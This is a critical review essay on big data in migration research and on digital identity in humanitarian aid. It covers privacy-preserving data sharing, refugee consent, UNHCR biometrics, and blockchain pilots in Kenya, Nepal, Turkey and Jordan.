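*New frontiers in migration statistics*, a review from August 2025, covers 35 studies of international migration outside emergencies and concludes that the use of big data is still largely experimental. It recommends combining the new sources with traditional statistics and interviews. This advice is sensible but hardest to follow where it is needed most. Bircan (2024) observes in *Augmentation or replication?* that countries with few official statistics often also have limited internet use, so both the new data and the means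 of checking them are poor.

### Ways of sharing private data

Most of these data belong to companies, and Salah and colleagues describe several ways for researchers to use them. The simplest is a non-disclosure agreement, under which the company gives a copy to a chosen team, as in the Turkish challenge. The company has a legal claim if someone misuses the data, but few practical ways to prevent it. With remote access, researchers sign a similar agreement and work on cleaned data without receiving a copy. Salah and colleagues consider this mostly a logistical difference, although the company can cut off a team that breaks the rules.

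A query interface protects the records better. Researchers send a question, such as how many phones moved from one city to another in March, and get only the answer. The interface is expensive to build, and careless design can still expose someone. For example, if one query covers a whole village and the next covers everyone except one man, a researcher can work out his record by subtracting the second answer from the first.

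Differential privacy defends against this trick by adding random noise to each answer, so that one person's record makes little difference to it. A number called ε limits that difference. Adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any given answer by at most e^ε, which is about 1.1 if ε is 0.1. Salah and colleagues illustrate differential privacy with federated learning, a separate technique in which a model is trained at one data centre after another. Federated learning keeps the raw data where they are, but the finished model may still reveal something about them unless someone also adds noise.

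A company can also share only indicators it has computed, such as estimated wealth by district, or synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate the real ones. Both can protect individuals well, but outsiders have to trust the company's calculations. In data collaboratives, which are partnerships between companies and public bodies, staff called data stewards arrange the sharing. The private partner handles consent and legal permission, so protection depends heavily on how seriously it takes them.

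None of these methods reliably protects a group. A map without names could still show that the Syrians in a city spend their evenings in two particular streets, and a mob or police planning identity checks could use it. Adding noise would not prevent this, because the pattern does not depend on any one person, and finding such patterns is the purpose of the research. Salah lists three conditions that UNHCR set for the Turkish project: refugees had to permit the sharing, nobody should be able to identify individuals, and other governments should not be able to track specific refugees. None of these conditions covers harm to refugees as a group, although the organisers asked researchers to avoid statements that could hurt refugees or stir up hostility.

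The consent condition was also weaker than it looks, because the organisers relied on a research clause in the contract that every customer had to accept to get a phone line. A refugee who needed a phone hardly had a free choice.

Bircan and colleagues suggest merging small migrant groups in published figures or delaying publication. Both would help, but researchers would lose some of the detail and speed that make big data attractive.

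### How companies gain from refugees' data

The chapter's case study is about digital identity. More than a billion people have no legal identity, which can shut them out of schools, hospitals and banks. The UN's development goals call for solving this by 2030, and Salah and colleagues write that banks, technology firms and phone operators are the main promoters of digital identity as the solution. Banks and operators stand to gain because, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, everyone who gets an identity becomes a potential customer.

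Aid agencies do the difficult work of questioning people and entering their answers, while a significant part of their funding goes to the suppliers of the systems. Banks deliver cash aid, mobile operators hand out SIM cards and offer mobile banking, and technology firms sell products ranging from blockchain to machine learning. These suppliers gain access to data on millions of people without having to find them. Donors could pay for the agencies' own systems instead, but the authors say this is not the preferred option.

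According to this account, companies gain fees, customers and data. The fees are the easiest to believe, since someone has to be paid for the systems. New customers are plausible too, though many refugees are poor, and Korkmaz himself argued in 2018 that a digital ID does not change that. The data are the least certain gain. A company that can see refugees' records may be bound by contract not to use them for other purposes, and the account doesn't quote such a contract or name a company that broke one. It is reasonable to worry that companies will exploit the records, but having access to them doesn't prove that they do.

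Taylor and Meissner's *A Crisis of Opportunity* (2020) offers better evidence that companies profit from migration data, though in a different market. It draws on about 200 interviews and on fieldwork between 2012 and 2019 to describe how technology firms responded to the 2015 arrivals in Europe by rebranding existing products as tools for predicting migration. Unlike a statistics office, a firm doesn't have to explain whom it counts as a migrant, so it can choose whichever definition sells, even "someone who tweets about a particular place". Because its customers are governments that want control, it tends to present migration as a risk to the country of arrival rather than to the people moving.

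Salah and colleagues accept that digital identity can bring refugees and undocumented people into the financial system and let them take part in the economy as customers and employees. But they object that companies set the terms and that these people's rights and freedoms remain "incomplete". They do not list the missing rights, but their example of the Rohingya suggests two: a real chance to refuse without losing help, and a clear explanation of what they were agreeing to. When the UN collected their biometrics, many Rohingya refugees did not fully understand the forms or feared what would happen if they refused.

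The chapter also names biased algorithms, opaque decisions and function creep as serious risks, but leaves their analysis to another chapter in the volume, by Canca, Salah and Erman. So it adds little to what Korkmaz says about these problems elsewhere.

### Research access and surveillance

The three authors want companies to open more data to researchers, but they also fear what governments and companies could do with such data. The conflict between these positions is greater than they admit in the chapter. They call for strong encryption and open discussion of the risks, and conclude that the effort will be worthwhile. By 2026 there was more reason to worry, because Bircan and colleagues report that European governments bought phone data to track displacement from Ukraine in 2022 before anyone had set standards for checking the data or telling the people concerned.

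They make three demands. Whoever publishes an indicator should state whom it leaves out and which decisions it is fit to inform. No important finding should rest on a single source. Researchers should retest an indicator whenever a platform changes its rules or a crisis disrupts normal movement. These practices would make the reporting more honest, and critics could quote the stated limits when a ministry misuses an indicator, but the practices would not prevent the misuse.

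Better coverage can make some people worse off. The woman whose phone is in her husband's name may lose out if an aid agency plans for fewer women than have arrived, so she has good reason to want the records corrected. But an undocumented man who avoids phones and social media may be safer because he is missing from the same data.

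## Interviews and case studies on digital identity in humanitarian aid

Korkmaz wrote *Blockchain for refugees* in January 2018, when cryptocurrency speculation had put blockchain in the news. He thought the technology might let refugees hold a digital ID and receive aid or loans securely. He also had doubts about poverty and tracking, and told readers to look at the motives of the companies involved. He objected that aid agencies' pilot projects seemed to hand refugees a solution from above, and said somebody ought to find out what refugees expected and wanted.

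Three years later, he looked at such projects more closely in the Red Cross study. Slavin and colleagues asked their 24 interviewees seven questions about the uses of digital identity, how to manage the data, who pays, how organisations can share records, what to do without an internet connection, who controls the data, and what training users need. They also reviewed the literature and studied the projects in Kenya, Nepal and Turkey.

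### A cash pilot in Kenya

The Netherlands Red Cross built a platform called 121 to send cash directly to people in need, and completed a trial in Kenya in December 2020. People registered themselves by answering questions on a web page that looked like a WhatsApp chat, or by listening to a recorded voice. Those without a suitable phone could use a Kenya Red Cross tablet. The money arrived through M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone.

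The company Tykn supplied the self-sovereign identity (SSI) part. In theory, once one organisation had checked a woman's details and given her a credential, the next would accept it without questioning her again. But few people had smartphones, and connections were poor. The team never finished the decentralised storage, so the wallets stayed in central storage. Their owners therefore did not have the control that SSI is meant to give them.

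The software worked, but the team concluded that SSI "currently has no value for the 121 platform". Inadequate phones were only part of the problem. Aid organisations preferred to work with partners who knew the people concerned, or to have a human check those people, rather than accept a digital credential. The team also knew of no country that had adapted its rules to allow wider use of such credentials. A credential that nobody else accepts offers its holder little more than a record in the agency's own database, and it costs more to run. The team returned to central storage, though it said the experiment had improved privacy practices and led to self-registration.

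The pilot also revealed a conflict that phones cannot resolve. Agencies want to know whether an applicant already receives aid elsewhere, but someone who controls her own record can leave that out. The team considered requiring people to share their aid history when they register, which would help prevent double payments but take away the choice that SSI is supposed to give them.

### Tokens by text message in Nepal

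Sikka, which means "coin" in Nepali, is a payment system that World Vision's innovation lab in Kathmandu built for places with few banks. An aid organisation registers people in its own way and gives Sikka their phone numbers. Sikka opens a wallet for each number and puts tokens in it. A token stands for whatever the organisations and shopkeepers have agreed, such as a sum of cash or a bag of rice. The recipient spends it at a shop or a financial cooperative by sending a text message from any basic phone. Sikka records the transfer on the Ethereum blockchain, and a second message confirms it.

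Sikka is an odd choice for a study of digital identity, because its partners handle identification. It is also less decentralised than the word "blockchain" suggests, since one organisation controls it and keeps the wallets on its own servers.

Slavin and colleagues report that Sikka's cost per recipient fell from 6.972 US dollars in 2018 to 1.54 in 2019:

(6.972 − 1.54) / 6.972 ≈ 0.78

The cost fell by 78 percent. The 2019 pilot paid about 5,500 dollars to 73 people, or about 75 dollars each, and the cost was about 2 percent of that aid. The total cost for all 73 people was about 112 dollars, compared with 509 dollars at the 2018 rate, a saving of just under 400 dollars.

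The three authors do not say how many people took part in 2018, which matters because fixed costs per person fall as the number of recipients rises. Suppose a distribution costs 100 dollars to set up and 50 cents per recipient. The average is then 7.17 dollars with 15 recipients and 1.50 dollars with 100, so the same system looks 79 percent cheaper without any technical improvement. Blockchain and message fees came to less than 50 cents per person in the real pilot, so more than a dollar went on something else. The comparison is also between two trials of Sikka. To find out whether the blockchain saves money, an aid organisation would need to compare Sikka with the cost of giving the same people cash by hand or through ordinary mobile money.

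The evidence supports a more modest claim than Slavin and colleagues' description of Sikka as "highly effective over time in a variety of contexts". World Vision later used it during the Covid-19 pandemic, but customers of small phone companies had trouble sending and receiving the messages, and some people could not redeem their tokens without help.

### Training certificates in Turkey

Two business chambers in the Turkish city of Gaziantep offered displaced people vocational training and Turkish lessons. Many other organisations also ran courses without coordinating, and people took them more or less at random. The company Gravity gave trainees digital wallets for their certificates. A trainee could send a certificate to an employer, who could check in a web browser that one of the chambers had issued it. Previously, chamber staff visited employers to introduce trainees in person.

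A wallet makes more sense here than in the Kenyan pilot, because a job seeker wants to show her record to strangers who have some reason to doubt it.

Slavin and colleagues write that the product improves refugees' chances of employment, but they don't say how many trainees used it or how many found work. Most of their evidence comes from Gravity: a pitch to investors and donors, interviews with its chief executive and its project manager, and an article by the project manager, which is also the source of the chambers' praise. Slavin and colleagues chose Gravity partly because it had published more about its project than others had, which favours companies that are good at publicity. They do report that about 5 percent of users had difficulty registering, for example because they had no active SIM card, and that unequal access to phones could exclude women in particular.

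### Recommendations for aid organisations

Slavin and colleagues make fifteen recommendations. Several concern political will and shared standards, because they consider agreement between organisations harder to achieve than the engineering. They advise aid organisations to adopt open standards from other sectors and to lobby for systems that can exchange records. Interviewees said this is difficult because agencies compete for money, need different information and often distrust the quality of data. One manager, however, said that some organisations trust other people's data more than their own because they know only the flaws in their own.

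The authors also recommend spending on staff skills before buying technology. A data specialist at a UN agency said it took three years of working at full speed to turn a data protection policy into practical guidelines.

Donors often pay for a pilot but not for the work that follows, and they tend to see identity systems as office overheads. Slavin and colleagues suggest that philanthropists and public donors fund the systems as a public good, and that ordinary programme grants cover software subscriptions. Tykn's chief executive, Jimmy Snoek, hoped that banks and phone companies would pay for identity verification. This would relieve aid budgets, but it would also turn refugees' identities into a source of income, which is close to what Korkmaz had warned about in 2018. However, Snoek said that Tykn had lost business by refusing to collect users' data.

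For people without a phone or a connection, the authors recommend paper barcodes, shared devices and guardianship, in which a trusted person manages someone else's credentials. Guardianship is dangerous if a woman's guardian is her violent husband. A voice check or a key split among several people could limit his power, though he could still pressure her. Later projects also used simple tools. UNICEF's *How blockchain can transform humanitarian cash transfers at scale* describes a Nairobi trial in which all 49 participants received money using basic phones. UN Innovation Network's *From weeks to minutes* describes a project in Nepal that gives families without phones a card with a QR code.

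### Consent when aid depends on it

The remaining recommendations are about consent and training. Slavin and colleagues want organisations to educate both staff and recipients, to learn from recipients in return, and to make suppliers build explanations into their software. Gravity's project manager described an interface that shows users how refusing to share data will affect their access to services and then asks them to confirm. This informs recipients honestly, but a mother cannot freely refuse if her family may lose its food as a result.

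Consent justifies the use of someone's data only if they could have refused. Training can help people understand what they are agreeing to, but it doesn't make them free to refuse when they need the food. Several interviewees pointed to this imbalance of power. Safia Verjee of the Kenya Red Cross added that people could enter their own data but could not decide which organisations saw which parts.

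Snoek argued that people should be able to refuse digital identity from the start and to have their data removed later. Removal is hard in practice, since UNHCR has a duty to archive data and donors or the law may require other organisations to keep records. A researcher at a human rights organisation said that people need, at the very least, a usable way to contest decisions. Paul Currion of the payments company Disberse warned that digital identity might remove the strategies refugees now use to resist or work around the rules. For instance, a family might register as two households because one ration is too small. An agency would call this fraud, but it may also be the family's only way to appeal.

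None of the fifteen recommendations requires organisations to meet these demands by offering aid outside the system, deleting records on request or hearing complaints. This is the study's most serious omission, because its interviewees had explained why such measures were necessary.

Biometrics carry higher risks, since nobody can replace a fingerprint. UNHCR began scanning irises in 2002 so that Afghans returning from Pakistan could not claim assistance twice. By the end of 2023 it held fingerprints and iris scans of 15.7 million people, according to *UNHCR and Biometrics* (2025), a chapter in a book edited by Seyla Benhabib and Ayelet Shachar. Between 2018 and 2021, Bangladesh gave Myanmar data on 830,000 Rohingya refugees, including biometrics, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. The data came from a joint registration by Bangladesh and UNHCR. One refugee told Human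 Rights Watch, "I could not say no because I needed the Smart Card." UNHCR denies that it broke its own data policy.

In Kenya, UNHCR handed registration over to the government in 2016, and UNHCR's biometric data became part of the national register. An estimated 40,000 people in the refugee data were Kenyan citizens. When some who had registered as children turned eighteen, the state refused them national identity cards because their fingerprints marked them as foreigners.

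UNHCR's rules let people refuse biometrics on legitimate grounds. UNHCR also acknowledges that someone with no other source of food may not be able to consent freely, and its rules then let it rely on another justification, such as the person's vital interests. It can therefore proceed without consent from the people least able to refuse. This is arguably more honest than treating a forced signature as consent, but it makes strict limits and a means of complaint more important. *UNHCR and Biometrics* finds the means of complaint weak. The agency's inspector general can investigate and discipline individual staff but offers refugees no remedy, and UN immunity keeps cases out of national courts. A review committee provided for in a 2022 policy could help once it exists. Citizens have more recourse; in 2019, for example, Jamaica's supreme court struck down a national biometric ID law.

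### Asking refugees

The federation set the questions for the Red Cross study and approved the choice of cases, and the interviewees could ask for changes to the final draft. The study still reports the failure of SSI in a Red Cross project, so it is not an advertisement. The small size of the pilots is a greater limitation. A pilot with 73 people can show that a payment system works, but not that it would suit a million, and the study does not say how many people used the Kenyan system.

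*Identity at the margins* (Schoemaker, Baslan and colleagues, 2020) had already reported interviews and other qualitative research with 198 refugees in Lebanon, Jordan and Uganda. The refugees knew little or nothing about how organisations managed their data and usually had no choice about what data they gave. But they also worked to negotiate the identities available to them, which supports Currion's warning. Schoemaker took part in the Red Cross focus group, so the authors had access to someone who knew these findings, but their bibliography does not include the article. The article would have helped them judge whether education alone could make consent meaningful.

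Margie Cheesman, another member of the focus group, wrote a chapter on decentralised identity with Slavin for the volume Korkmaz edited in 2021. Cheesman says they urge caution about the utopian associations of SSI and blockchain. Cheesman's 2026 Caribou report, *Digital Identity and Migration*, draws on fieldwork with migrants, asylum seekers and refugees in Kenya and Germany. It also examines DIGID, the Red Cross project that supported the 2021 study.

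### Biometrics and blockchain in 2025 and 2026

Lack of money has recently slowed registration more than objections to biometrics have. UNHCR supported the individual registration of 1.9 million people in 2025, often with biometrics, down from 2.7 million in 2024. Funding shortfalls had cut its registration capacity by almost half and left it less able to verify its data, according to UNHCR's *Access to territory, registration and documentation* (2026).

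Agencies are also moving services online. UNHCR (2025) described its Digital Gateway, where refugees can book appointments and follow their cases, as ready for worldwide use in 2026 after launches in four countries. WFP has a similar portal that lets people see and manage the data it holds about them. WFP registered 2 million people in Gaza through the portal in 2025, when few could realistically have refused. Both systems may let people see more of their own records, but the agencies still run them.

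Most blockchain projects in aid have stayed small. *Conjuring Blockchain Pilot Humanitarian Aid* (2024) counts more than sixty since about 2016, mostly short pilots, and describes aid workers in Jordan who saw one as a staged spectacle. The main exception is WFP's Building Blocks, the system used at the supermarket in Azraq. It had reached about 6 million people by 2025 and transferred more than $760 million, according to the UN Innovation Network's *How the Building Blocks blockchain network is transforming humanitarian aid* (2026).

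But it has not made refugees the owners of their identities. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Jordan refugee camp that runs on blockchain* reported in 2018 that WFP's Houman Haddad imagined a refugee leaving his camp with a digital wallet. In 2026, agencies are still exploring whether refugees could carry self-sovereign identities. Building Blocks had saved WFP $3.5 million in bank fees by 2023, and the UN network estimates that it prevented $270 million of overlapping aid in Ukraine. The larger saving depends on agencies sharing information about the aid they have given, not on refugees controlling that information. The estimate also counts a second payment to a family as waste, even if the family needed both.

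Other UN bodies now want blockchain mainly for payments. The UN Development Programme is expanding its use of blockchain after trials, according to Biometric Update's *UNDP moves to scale blockchain based digital payments after successful pilots*. The agency says the trials cut the cost of delivering aid in Syria from 10 percent to 2 percent. Cheaper transfers would be welcome, but they do not require a refugee to control a digital identity, or even to have one.

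### Conditional support and a harsher verdict

Slavin and colleagues conclude that digital identity could benefit both organisations and recipients if organisations pay attention to local conditions and build in safeguards. They leave open whether any single organisation should invest in it. The monograph is much harsher. In its conclusion, *How Can We Resist?*, Korkmaz (2024) counts UN agencies among the bodies that test surveillance technology on refugees at the expense of aid budgets.

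The dates do not show that Korkmaz changed his mind. He had published his main warnings in 2018, and he wrote the Red Cross study with two others to answer a client's questions. The two works also differ in subject, as the study is about how an aid organisation can use a tool responsibly and the monograph is about who gains from the whole business. An aid organisation can treat every recipient in a pilot well and still help its supplier develop a product for less scrupulous customers. The Red Cross study notes that the aid sector "both benefits from and informs" private technology, but presents this as an opportunity.

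The main disagreement is about what aid organisations should do. Slavin and colleagues praise the public-private partnership in Gaziantep and advise these organisations to adapt products companies have already developed. If the monograph is right, buying better products from the same companies would continue the cycle.

The Kenyan pilot provides some evidence for each side. Its funders included the GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association, and the team tested an unproven technology, self-sovereign identity (SSI), on people in need, who gained nothing from that part of the pilot. This is close to the cycle Korkmaz describes. But the team then dropped SSI instead of promoting it, and published its reasons.
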